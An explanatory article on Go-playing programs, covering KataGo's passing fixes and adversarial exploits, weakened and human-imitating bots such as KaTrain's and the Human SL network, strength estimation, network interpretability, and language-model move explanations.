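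Preventing an engine from passing can force it to make a bad move. In a position called seki, neither player can safely fill the last shared spaces between two groups, because the opponent would then capture. Human players would leave those spaces empty and pass. In one such position, ordinary KataGo with 128 visits passed correctly, but a version that couldn't pass would eventually have to play there and lose its stones.

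Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the defended version, and it exploited a different weakness, the trouble with ring-shaped groups mentioned earlier. That attack also worked against KataGo with the passing defence turned off and with far more search, so early passing couldn't explain its success. FAR AI reports that Wu began training KataGo on positions with these groups in December 2022, and that a retrained adversary could still beat the updated networks.

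KataGo has since changed how its search handles passing. Version 1.16.0, from April 2025, added a setting called enableMorePassingHacks, which is on by default for both play and analysis. When a pass would end the game, the setting makes KataGo search both passing and other moves properly, if it has enough visits. An October 2025 release also stopped KataGo from applying one of its learned corrections to positions that follow a pass, where the correction could mix up unrelated evaluations. These changes work through search, so they don't help someone who plays against the network without it. According to KataGo's training site, the 1.18 series, from August 2026, also fixed some of the rules used for generating training games.

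## The case for imitating human players

KataGo's hand-written settings make it pass, resign and vary its openings more like a person, but it still plays far better than its opponents. An amateur who wants an even game needs a weaker program, which developers can produce by shortening the search or adding random errors. Supporters of imitation think a program weakened this way is a poor opponent because it makes mistakes that no person would make. They want a program to learn its moves, including its mistakes, from games between people.

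In the 2026 master's thesis *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, Rautureau distinguishes human-level play from human-like play. Developers can bring a program to human level by limiting its computation, but observers have found the resulting play synthetic and unnatural. Rautureau calls this evidence anecdotal. An OGS user made one such complaint in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, describing weakened bots that play like gods for most of the game and then lose it with a silly blunder. Such a bot could win half its games against 5-kyu players, and so be accurately rated 5 kyu, without playing like them.

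### Gentle moves that look natural

Researchers took up this problem before AlphaGo. Ikeda and Viennot (2012) observed that Go programs were already strong enough for most amateurs, but that there was very little research on entertaining or coaching them. They listed what an entertaining program would need. In *Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go* (2013), they developed methods for two of these needs and applied them to Nomitan, a Monte Carlo program.

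In position control, the program keeps the game close by deliberately choosing gentle or weak moves, but they have to look natural. Suppose it leads by 20 points and needs to give back 5. Filling in five points of its own territory would show the opponent that it was no longer trying. Defending a corner that was already safe while a 5-point move remained elsewhere would look more natural, because many amateurs do the same. Shi explains in *Position Control and Production of Strategies for Deep Learning Go Programs* that how natural the moves look probably affects how much weaker players enjoy the game.

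The other method gives the program human-like preferences, such as favouring territory in the centre. Shi, Fan and colleagues later had trouble applying both methods to the newest programs.

### KaTrain's weakened bots

KaTrain's developer, sanderl, in *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, described several ways to weaken KataGo. The bots had played about 6,000 games on OGS in three weeks. KaTrain lists their approximate OGS ranks:

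| Bot | How it chooses a move | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Plays the network's first choice, without search | About 5 dan |
| ScoreLoss | Chooses at random, favouring moves that lose fewer points | 8 kyu to 4 dan or higher |
| Policy Weighted | Chooses at random, favouring moves with a higher policy probability | 12 kyu to 2 dan |
| Blinded Policy | Takes a random selection of legal moves and plays the policy's favourite among them | About 8 kyu |

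In ScoreLoss, the chance of playing a move is proportional to e^(−strength × points lost). With strength at 0.5, a move that loses 2 points is 37% as likely as the best move, and one that loses 10 points is 0.7% as likely. The bot rarely misjudges whether a large group will live, because that would lose too many points. But in the endgame, where losing a single point is a serious mistake, a move that loses 1 point is still 61% as likely as the best move. sanderl considered the endgame the bot's main weakness.

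Blinded Policy has a different flaw. With the settings in sanderl's example, it considers five moves plus about a third of all legal moves. If there are 300 legal moves, it considers 104 of them, and the three moves the network rates highest are all missing about 28% of the time. An override makes the bot play the top move when the policy gives it a probability of at least 95%. Even so, sanderl found that the best move in the selection was often bad enough to look strange.

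Another bot tried to win by about 2 points, giving points away whenever its lead was larger. It couldn't find bad enough moves quickly enough against kyu players. A player called jlt, who was 4 or 5 kyu on OGS, lost every game by more than 35 points and noticed that the bot played strange moves when it was ahead. KaTrain includes a version called KataJigo, which aims to win by half a point and tends to answer a mistake by immediately making one itself.

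KaTrain also offers a Calibrated Rank Bot, which covers 15 kyu to 3 dan. Its developers used GNU Go, Pachi and other programs to calibrate its strength. They wanted it to play at an even strength from the opening to the endgame, without a beginner's serious blunders.

sanderl also explained why it is hard to make these bots err like people. A person may well misread a corner and lose 20 stones there. The same person would hardly ever ignore a direct threat to capture 20 stones on the next move. Both mistakes can cost the same number of points, so a bot that chooses by points lost can't tell them apart.

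Policy probabilities don't identify the urgent moves either. If two moves would both save a corner, each may get about 50%, while a standard opening move can get more than 80% even though several alternatives are fine.

In the same discussion, Bill Spight proposed training a policy on games between 10-kyu players and combining it with the engine's normal search. The program would then consider the same moves as weak players but judge them well. sanderl replied that this would certainly work but would take more time.

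### Maia and its successors

Chess researchers Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had already trained nine networks on a total of more than 100 million human games from the site Lichess, as they describe in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. Each network learned from the games of players near a different rating, from 1100 to 1900.

Maia's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its first choice was the move a person had played, reached 53%. Versions of the engines Leela and Stockfish, which aim to play the best move, scored around 43% and 38%. When a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

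*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the latest version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves. On the same positions, the original Maia matched 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, and Allie, a larger network from another team, 55.9% with the help of search. The test left out the first ten moves of each game and moves made under severe time pressure.

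### KataGo's Human SL network

The Human SL network, released in July 2024, imitates human Go players as Maia imitates human chess players. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) explain in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* that one network covers every rank, whereas the first Maia needed a separate network for each level. The Human SL network takes the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game, and predicts the next move and the result.

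Users choose whom to imitate by setting a profile. "rank_5k" imitates a 5-kyu player from after AlphaZero's style of opening became popular, and "preaz_5k" imitates one from before then. Both kinds of profile cover ranks from 20 kyu to 9 dan. Profiles such as "proyear_1850" imitate professionals from a given year between 1800 and 2023.

The network has learned to reflect changes in playing style. In the OGS announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer pointed out that the network's predictions for professionals shift sharply around 2017 and 2018, when professionals began to invade corners at the 3-3 point much more often.

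KataGo's release notes show what an early version of the network predicted for Black in a single position at three ranks:

| Profile | Predicted move | What the move does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | J17 | Follows White's last move and plays directly against the stone |
| 1 dan | H17 or H16 | Spoils White's local shape or wedges into it |
| 9 dan | G14 | Strikes a specific weak point in White's position |

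KataGo's normal analysis confirmed that G14 was one of the best moves. The 1-dan moves show some knowledge of good shape, and the network predicted that some 1-dan players would poke at White's weaknesses in other ways. These differences would be hard to produce by adding noise to a strong engine, because a noisy engine that missed G14 might play anywhere, while the 20-kyu profile specifically predicts that Black will follow White.

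### Turning predictions into moves

KataGo's *Analysis Engine* guide recommends that a program choose its move at random according to the network's probabilities, without search. If the network gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, the program should play the third about one time in ten. Always playing the first would remove the variety found among real players.

The guide also tells users to include recent moves in the input, because people respond to what has just happened.

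Some old game records leave out the passes, and at weaker ranks the human-imitating network may pass before the borders are finished. To prevent this, the guide suggests having KataGo's main network search at least 50 positions and passing only if that search ranks a pass as the best move. Otherwise, the program picks a human-like move other than a pass.

For a stronger opponent with a human style, the guide combines the two networks. The Human SL network proposes moves, KataGo's search evaluates them, and the program multiplies each human probability by exp(utility ÷ 0.5). Here utility is the engine's combined value for winning and points. In this invented position, only the winrate differs:

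| Move | Human probability | Winrate lost | Probability after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25 percentage points | 39% |
| B | 30% | 5 percentage points | 43% |
| C | 10% | None | 18% |

The program still plays the popular mistake fairly often, but no longer most of the time. Lowering the divisor below 0.5 makes it avoid mistakes more strictly. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* added a 9-dan configuration with search and describes its play as very strong and possibly slightly superhuman, with some human style remaining.

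The Human SL network can also influence the search. In one configuration, about 90% of visits at each position follow the moves that people of the chosen rank would probably play. KataGo's main network still evaluates the positions at the end of those sequences. The resulting score is closer to what KataGo would predict if people of that rank continued the game.

A variant of this recipe predicts human replies only for the opponent, which could help White in a handicap game. Suppose a trick play loses 10 points against the correct reply and gains 15 against any other. A normal search would soon find the correct reply and value the trick at −10. But if only 30% of 5-kyu players would find that reply, the trick gains 7.5 points on average against them. If 80% of the search's visits followed the human predictions and the rest found the correct reply, the search would value the trick at about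 +4. KataGo also reduces the visits given to very bad replies, so the real figure would be lower. The guide warns that this method might not work well, or might work "too" well and backfire.

Users can also run the Human SL network alone with a normal search, but this makes it stronger than its profile, because even a few visits let it solve tactics that weak players would miss. Its winrates are also less reliable, because White is usually the stronger player in handicap records, and in some other games people resigned early, played badly out of frustration, misrepresented their rank or cheated with an engine.

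### Does a 3-kyu profile play like a 3-kyu player?

Hsueh and Ikeda tested how different ways of choosing a move affect the network's strength. They had it play programs of roughly known rank, with 200 games in each pairing:

| Human SL profile | Opponent | Games won with the most likely move | Games won with a random choice by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
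| 3 kyu | Pachi, set to 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi, set to 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

A program that always plays the most likely human move is too strong, because it works like a majority vote. If six players out of ten find a winning move and four choose a losing one, the program always plays the winning move. Anderson and colleagues had noticed the same effect in Maia, and compared playing the 1100-rated version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players.

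Random choice should avoid this problem, but it made the program somewhat weaker than its rank. A single terrible move can lose a game, and the network's probabilities aren't perfect. If the network gave a total of 1% probability at each turn to moves that no one of that rank would play, the program would have a 70% chance of making at least one in 120 turns.

Hsueh and Ikeda raised each move's probability to a power slightly above 1. A power of 1.2 turns a 60–40 choice into about 62–38, but it more than halves the probability of a 1% move relative to the favourite. Combined with a separate correction for distance, powers of 1.2, 1.05 and 1.2 gave the three profiles win rates of 51%, 49% and 48%. Hsueh and Ikeda found no pattern for predicting the right power at other ranks. The profiles played only against other programs, so it's unclear how they would do against people.

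The correction for distance addressed the network's tendency to play farther from the opponent's last move than people do. People often answer near that move, especially weaker players. Hsueh and Ikeda measured the distance between the two moves by adding the horizontal distance, the vertical distance and the larger of the two. The average was 6.6 for 16-kyu players and 11.6 for the network's 16-kyu profile. At 9-dan, it was 8.8 for players and 10.4 for the network.

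Shi and colleagues had already weighted moves by their distance from the previous move. Hsueh and Ikeda used a smoother version that gave nearby moves up to 26 times the weight of distant ones. Move-matching accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.8% at 16 kyu and from 56.3% to 57.8% at 9 dan.

In one game between 1-kyu players, Black played at R12 and White answered next to it at Q12. The network had assigned Q12 a probability of only 7.7%, compared with 72.0% for a large breakthrough at J12. The correction raised Q12 to 41.3% and lowered J12 to 24.1%.

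Part of this gap may come from how the test used the network. Hsueh and Ikeda describe the network as not taking the previous few positions as input, but according to KataGo's guide, users should include recent moves. If the test left out those moves, the network had no information about where the opponent had just played, and the correction would have restored some of that information.

### Why strong players need more than a first instinct

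According to KataGo's guide, the network without search can match a player's strength up to somewhere in the middle or upper dan ranks, but it falls behind stronger players. The release notes compare its predictions to a top player's first instinct before any reading. Strong players often reject that instinct after checking it, so a network that only predicts it will sometimes choose a move they would not play.

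Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested this by training pairs of models to adjust the Human SL network's predictions. Both models in a pair learned from the same games, but only one saw KataGo's search results for the candidate moves. Carlson measured the prediction error with a score based on the probability each model gave to the move actually played:

| Players | Reduction in prediction error from search |
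|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% |

The benefit for professionals is small but clearly above zero. It also appears in games played before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so it can't come only from professionals memorising engine moves. Hsueh and Ikeda found a similar effect when they blended the Human SL network with KataGo's main network, which raised move-matching accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for professional games from 2012 and by 2.0 for games from 2022.

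Carlson found a much larger effect in chess. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, a model with search matched 66.1% of the players' moves, while the version of Maia-3 it started from matched 60.1%. Search helped most when Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

The amateur results are compatible with the guide's claim that the network starts to fall short below professional level, because Carlson measured prediction and the guide is about playing strength. A network can predict most of a 7-dan player's moves and still lose to that player, because a few positions in each game depend on accurate reading.

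### A strength score for every move

In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) trained a network to estimate a player's strength from each move, then used its scores to steer the search towards a chosen rank.

The scores rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to compare competitors. Each competitor has a positive strength λ (lambda), and the probability that i beats j is

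λᵢ ÷ (λᵢ + λⱼ)

A competitor with a strength of 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with a strength of 1. Chen and colleagues write each strength, λ, as e^β, where β (beta) is the network's strength score, so a competitor whose β is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning.

It is hard to judge a player's rank from a single move, since a 3-kyu player often finds the same move as a 9-dan player. In each training step, Chen and colleagues sampled seven moves from each rank and averaged the scores for each rank. They trained the network to put these averages in order, from 9 dan down to the weakest rank. They used 495,000 training games from FoxWeiqi, a large Go server, split evenly among eleven ranks from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan.

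The method estimates an unknown rank by averaging the scores of all the moves in a set of games and finding the rank with the closest average. It was right more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% with 100. An earlier method, which learned to assign each move to a rank separately, reached 49% with 100 games. If guesses one rank off also count as correct, the new method was right almost 80% of the time after a single game.

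These games came from random players of the same rank. Fifteen games by one person might be harder to judge because that person's habits would appear in all of them. Chen and colleagues also left out players below 5 kyu, whose ranks change quickly, so the method hasn't learned from the beginners who may most need a weaker opponent.

The Human SL network can also estimate ranks. The OGS announcement suggested adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each profile gives to the moves played, then comparing the totals. If one profile's probabilities are 2% higher on average than another's, it is about seven times as likely after 100 moves. In *Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time*, a user built a rank guesser from the network and applied it to a sample of OGS games. The results suggested that before the site adjusted its ranks in 2021, many players ranked below 10 kyu were much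 stronger than their rank.

### Steering the search towards a rank

Chen and colleagues call their playing program SE-MCTS. It changes the search formula described earlier to

V + c × (P − c₁ × D) × √(all visits so far) ÷ (1 + N)

As before, V is the move's average value, P its policy probability and N its number of visits. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the strength scores of the move and its continuations are from those of the target rank. The constant c sets the size of the exploration bonus, and c₁ sets the weight of D.

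Suppose c₁ is 0.5. A move with a policy probability of 40% and a D of 0.8 gets no bonus, because 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.8 is zero. A move with a probability of 25% and a D of 0.1 keeps 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.20, so the search explores it first. The penalty is the same whether a move is too strong or too weak for the target rank.

The first version of the program failed to adjust its strength because its search reached moves that people almost never play, which the network had not been trained to score. Chen and colleagues fixed this in the improved version, SE∞-MCTS, by adding an artificial weakest rank, made by replacing human moves with random legal ones.

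They compared both versions with a plain search and with an earlier method called SA-MCTS. That method runs a normal search, then chooses a move at random, with odds that depend on the number of visits. Each program played against the 5-dan setting of SE∞-MCTS:

| Program | Move-matching accuracy | Games won at the 9-dan setting | Games won at the 3–5 kyu setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 50.35% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
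| SA-MCTS | 42.56% | 75.6% | 8.0% |
| SE-MCTS | 52.87% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| SE∞-MCTS | 51.33% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

Only SE∞-MCTS could both change its strength and match more than half of the human moves, but its settings may not correspond to real ranks. Its 9-dan setting won 73.6% of games against its 5-dan setting, four ranks below. On KGS, as noted earlier, players won about 79% of games against opponents just one dan below them. FoxWeiqi's ranks may be closer together than those on KGS, but games against people would be needed to find out.

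### What move-matching accuracy measures

Chen and colleagues attribute SA-MCTS's low accuracy to its randomness, which they say makes its play less like human styles. But randomness lowers this score even when a program imitates people perfectly. Suppose 80% of 5-kyu players choose one move in a position and 20% choose another. A program that always plays the first move matches their choices 80% of the time, while one that plays each move as often as they do matches only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

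The gap of almost nine percentage points between SA-MCTS and SE∞-MCTS therefore comes partly from how the programs choose their final move. SE∞-MCTS's advantage over the plain search, about one percentage point, is a fairer measure of what the strength scores add. This advantage is larger at 3–5 kyu, where SE∞-MCTS matched 48.2% of moves and the plain search 46.9%, than at 9 dan, where they matched 53.7% and 53.1%.

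A high score on the move-matching test doesn't guarantee good play. SE-MCTS matched the most human moves but won no more than 6% of its games at any setting. The test uses positions from human games, so it doesn't measure how a program plays after making an odd move of its own.

Hsueh and Ikeda recommend also measuring likelihood, the typical probability that a model gives to the moves people played. In the 80–20 example, one model might predict 80% and 20%, and another 60% and 40%. Both rank the same move first, so their move-matching accuracy is the same. But the first model's likelihood is 0.61 and the second's is 0.55, so likelihood correctly ranks the first model higher.

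Neither measure has an obvious maximum. In *CogniPlay*, Rautureau and Piette (2025) criticise the original Maia tests for leaving out the best score any model could achieve. In the 80–20 example, that score would be 80%. Without such a figure for real games, it is hard to say how close Maia-3's 57.1% is to the best possible score.

Better imitation also makes cheating harder to detect, which worried several people in the OGS discussion. A server can compare a suspect's moves with KataGo's usual choices, but a cheater could now copy moves that look human. The developer answered that Crazy Stone and Zen had offered fairly strong human-like play since about 2013, and that chess sites also look at players' time use, mouse movements and window switching.

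### Is a typical move an understandable one?

The case for imitation in teaching assumes that people will understand moves other people would play. One OGS user argued that a 12-kyu player may not understand a superhuman sequence from KataGo, but could follow a review built around good moves that a 5-kyu player might find.

This is plausible when the two ranks are close, but a move that is typical of one group can mystify another. In the release's example, G14 was the most likely move for a 9-dan player, and a 20-kyu player would probably need an explanation to see why.

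Even a familiar move can be hard to explain. The Human SL network may predict that most 3-dan players would invade a corner, but it doesn't give their reasons. Some may have read out the sequence, some may be copying a professional game, and others may dislike letting the opponent have the corner. Rautureau argues that such an agent may show which decisions people make, but not how or why they make them.

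Rautureau adds that a player has to be able to use the advice in a real game, with limited memory and time. In research that Rautureau and Piette cite, expert chess players looked only about five moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, and ignored most of the possibilities. A program can choose the same move after examining hundreds of positions. If the move works only because of a variation 15 moves deep, a learner who copies it may not be able to continue correctly.

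A program can also match people's moves well without being designed to model how they think. In the Maia-3 comparison, the general language model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of the chess moves, more than Maia-2 did.

Rautureau and Piette propose imitating human limits instead of human moves. In their planned program, CogniPlay, a fast pattern-based stage separates promising moves from bad ones. If only one move looks promising, the program plays it at once. Otherwise, it searches the promising moves with limited memory. They intend to judge the program by how often its moves match those of human players and by asking people to rate qualities such as aggressiveness and tactical depth. Rautureau's thesis explores memory-limited search in Go.

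Ratings by people would also help evaluate the Human SL network. Hsueh and Ikeda measured its accuracy, distances and wins, but left the question of whether its moves look natural to players for later work. A further test would be needed to show whether people understand the moves, such as asking learners to explain a recommended move or to play on from it.

### Learning from copied mistakes

An engine that imitates human players accurately also makes their mistakes, which can be useful. Learners can practise punishing the errors that real opponents make, which they can't do against a superhuman engine. One OGS user, who was writing a thesis, hoped to use the network to find positions that typically trouble weak players and use them for teaching.

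The predictions can also help learners decide which mistakes to study, as in the comparisons by rank described earlier. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a player who keeps making a predictable kind of blunder knows what to work on, while a random slip may not be worth much study.

A learner may treat the opponent's moves as examples to follow, including the bad ones. Spight warned in the KaTrain discussion that a bot weakened to human strength could encourage bad habits, while a full-strength bot could serve as a model. The correction for distance shows how this might happen. It made the network's predictions more accurate by making it answer nearby more often, and a learner who played this program every day would see that habit constantly. In the 1-kyu game, the correction led the network to prefer Q12 to the large breakthrough at J12.

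Using the two networks together reduces the risk. The Human SL network can choose the opponent's moves, while KataGo's main network reviews the game and marks both sides' mistakes. The learner gets a human-like opponent, but the corrections still come from an engine whose preferred moves may be hard to understand.

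## The case for leaving the moves alone and explaining them

The moves that are hardest to understand may be the ones most worth studying. Club players can learn the usual human moves from other people. A superhuman engine can also show them moves that people wouldn't have found, but an engine that imitates people leaves most of those out. On this view, developers should keep the engine's play as it is and work on explaining it.

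Professional openings show what a program could miss by imitating people. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted the eight-move sequences that professionals played in the corners between 2003 and 2021. The sequence that became most popular after strong engines came out had been almost absent before 2017, and its share then rose to 18.7%. A network trained only on earlier professional games would hardly ever have suggested it. The Human SL network can imitate recent professionals who play such openings, but those professionals had probably learned them from engines.

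The argument for explaining an engine's moves instead of changing them doesn't apply to slack moves, because a learner gains little from hearing that the engine would have won either way. Someone who wants to keep the engine's unfamiliar moves can therefore accept KataGo's score utility, which discourages slack moves, and still object to making engines imitate people.

KataGo's displays show a learner what should happen next, but not which features of the position matter. Researchers have looked for those features inside the networks.

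### Reading Go terms from a network

Strong players use shared terms when they review games. An atari is a threat to capture stones on the next move, a cut separates two groups, and a pincer attacks a stone that has approached a corner. If a network's internal calculations contained something that matched these terms, a program might be able to use them to describe a position to a learner. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tested for such matches.

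Their data came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. They used 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments and a median of 14 words per comment. They recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms each comment contained, and did the same with 60 ordinary words for comparison.

They studied two networks. One learned to predict moves from 228,000 games and played at about 1 kyu on OGS. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo Zero did, and was far stronger.

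A network passes a position through a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Tomlin and colleagues fed every position into both networks and saved the numbers from each layer. Without changing the networks, they then fitted a simple statistical model, called a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of one layer's numbers to estimate the chance that the reviewer's comment contains a particular term. If such a simple model succeeds, the layer must already hold the information in a form that is easy to extract.

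The scores below come from the best layer for each term. A score is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random position whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Term | Rough meaning | Network trained on human games | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
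| Joseki | Standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move separating two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Make the opponent answer at once | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect four features directly on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. For example, they counted four adjacent stones of one colour in a row as a wall. Probes found these features most easily in the early layers, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 for the two networks. They predicted terms from the comments most easily from the later layers, with averages of 0.68 and 0.70.

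The word "eye" scores much lower than the rule-based features partly because reviewers don't mention everything they see. Two experienced players know that a group has eyes, so the reviewer leaves it out. Comments may also discuss a ko or a cut that never appeared in the game.

ELF OpenGo's scores were usually slightly higher than those of the network that imitated human games. This supports leaving an engine's play alone, because a network apparently doesn't have to copy people's moves for its calculations to correspond to the terms they use. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differed in strength and design. Only ELF OpenGo received the recent moves as input, which may explain its advantage on "ko".

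Predicting a reviewer's words falls far short of explaining a move. A nearly empty board makes "fuseki" likely whatever the best move is. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, as high as most of the best Go terms, probably because it often appears alongside some of them. The method also finds only correlations. A layer may encode that a position contains a ko even if the network doesn't use that information to choose a move, and Tomlin and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

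### Splitting an evaluation into patterns of stones

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) started from KataGo's evaluation of a position rather than from Go vocabulary. They removed stones, checked how the estimate of the winner changed, and worked out how much each combination of stones contributed to that estimate.

They measured White's advantage as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is White's winrate. An even position has an advantage of 0, and a 75% winrate is an advantage of about 1.1. Take an invented example with two white stones, A and B:

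| Stones on the board | White's winrate | White's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 |
| A only | 57% | 0.3 |
| B only | 55% | 0.2 |
| A and B | 75% | 1.1 |

Separately, the stones add 0.3 and 0.2. Together they add 1.1, so the remaining 0.6 belongs to the pair, perhaps because the two stones connect. For a larger pattern S, the calculation covers every subset T of its stones:

effect of S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

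Here v(T) is White's advantage with only the stones in T left on the board, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones.

The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each stone analyzed. Ten stones require 1,024 boards, and a hundred would require about 10^30. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose five white and five black stones in each position and treated the rest as fixed background.

Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to Go in two ways. They added patterns that take effect when any one of their stones is present, such as when either of two stones is enough to keep a group connected. They also corrected for boards where one side has many more stones, by subtracting the average evaluation for each imbalance. KataGo's training positions usually have similar numbers of black and white stones, and its evaluation levels off when the numbers are very uneven. Without a correction, the method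 produced mostly complicated patterns that applied to a single position. They could also penalise patterns of six or more stones.

More than 90% of the possible patterns then had little effect, and the rest reproduced KataGo's evaluations well. But each position still had 100 to 250 of these remaining patterns, too many to teach. Zhou and colleagues looked for smaller combinations that appeared in many of them and gave each combination a share of each pattern's effect. For example, if a five-stone pattern has an effect of 1, a three-stone combination within it receives 0.6.

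Professional players helped choose 50 combinations and compared the results with their own understanding. In one position, stones 1, 3 and 8 together favoured White more than stones 1, 2, 3 and 8 did. The professionals agreed, because stone 2 was a wasted move once the other three were in place. In the same position, stones 6, 7 and 8 had a value of +1.00 for White, while stones 3, 6 and 7 had a value of −1.15. Starting from an even game, changes of that size would move White's winrate to 73% and 24% respectively. The professionals couldn't explain why replacing stone 8 with stone 3 reversed the advantage.

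Zhou and colleagues present such disagreements as possible new insights into the game. The disagreements could also come from the method, because removing several stones creates boards that would never arise in a sensible game, and the network may evaluate them badly. The results don't establish which explanation is right. The professionals were also co-authors and helped choose the combinations, which may have made familiar shapes more common in the results. The experiments tested how well the patterns matched KataGo's evaluations, not whether anyone played better after studying them.

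### Explanations in words

Learners would usually rather read a sentence than a list of stone combinations. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to choose Go moves and explain them in words.

LoGos's developers sampled 10 million positions from human games, had KataGo analyse them, and used the analysis to build example answers. Each answer named the player to move, tried several moves with likely continuations, and picked the best. The developers trained LoGos on these answers together with 100,000 human comments on positions and worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1 for KataGo's top move, up to 0.8 for its second or third choice, and up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten. A more accurate winrate estimate also raised the reward.

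On 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time. KataGo's Human SL network scored 87.8% with a 9-dan profile, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from early 2025, scored 34.3%. The Human SL network still scored 67.4% with an 18-kyu profile, so the test is lenient, and the result alone doesn't establish that LoGos plays like a professional.

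Strong amateurs then judged LoGos's answers:

| | Correct explanation | Ambiguous explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right move | 121 | 60 | 37 |
| Wrong move | 4 | 1 | 3 |

LoGos recommended a right move in 218 of 226 answers, but only 121 of those moves came with a correct explanation. About one in six of the right moves had a wrong explanation. Some explanations misused Go terms, of which there are more than 600. Others were too vague to judge, such as a remark during the opening of a game about "establishing strong positional influence."

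The training helps explain this gap. The reward depended on the move, the winrate and the format of the answer, so LoGos could earn the full reward even if its explanation was false. A learner would probably find a false explanation harder to detect than a bad move, because checking with KataGo would only confirm that the move was good.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) examines a further-trained version of LoGos on positions designed to test its use of terms. The model generally recognised clearly inferior moves when its own winrate estimates clearly favoured one move, but it struggled to judge the strategic value of an atari, as beginners do. An atari often forces a reply, which lets the player keep the initiative, but the reply may also strengthen the opponent's stones. Praising a move for being an atari therefore doesn't explain its strategic value, which is the harder thing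 to judge.

A program could catch some mistakes in explanations by comparing them with an engine's analysis. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs about 69,000 positions from the Go Teaching Ladder, all commented on by dan-level reviewers, with KataGo's winrates, score leads, continuations and ownership estimates. A program could use the ownership estimates to check a claim that a corner is dead. A comment that a move faces the wrong direction would be harder to check, because no single number corresponds to that idea.

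### What professionals learned from engine moves

Professionals studied engines without waiting for better explanations. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to compare the winrate after the player's choice with the winrate after KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave 52% and the player's gave 50%, the player's move scored 98 out of 100.

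The quality of professional play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database, and compared the quality of those new moves with that of all the others. The table gives the differences in percentage points of winrate, taking other moves before the arrival of superhuman engines as zero:

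| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves had been noticeably worse than other moves. Afterwards they were almost as good, which suggests that professionals had become better at choosing when and how to depart from what others had played. Other moves improved less but account for most of the total improvement, because each game has only one first new move.

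To test whether the players had simply memorised engine moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21. Professionals were also still leaving known sequences earlier when the researchers counted 600,000 engine moves as known.

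These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out that players memorised a lot. A player might memorise Leela Zero's top reply, and if it differed from KataGo's, the test would count the move as the player's own. A player can also learn a local sequence in one corner and use it in a game that is otherwise new.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied a shorter period in more detail. They used Leela Zero to judge the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. They then compared play before and after February 2017, when Leela, an earlier program by Leela Zero's developer, became the first publicly available engine stronger than the best professionals.

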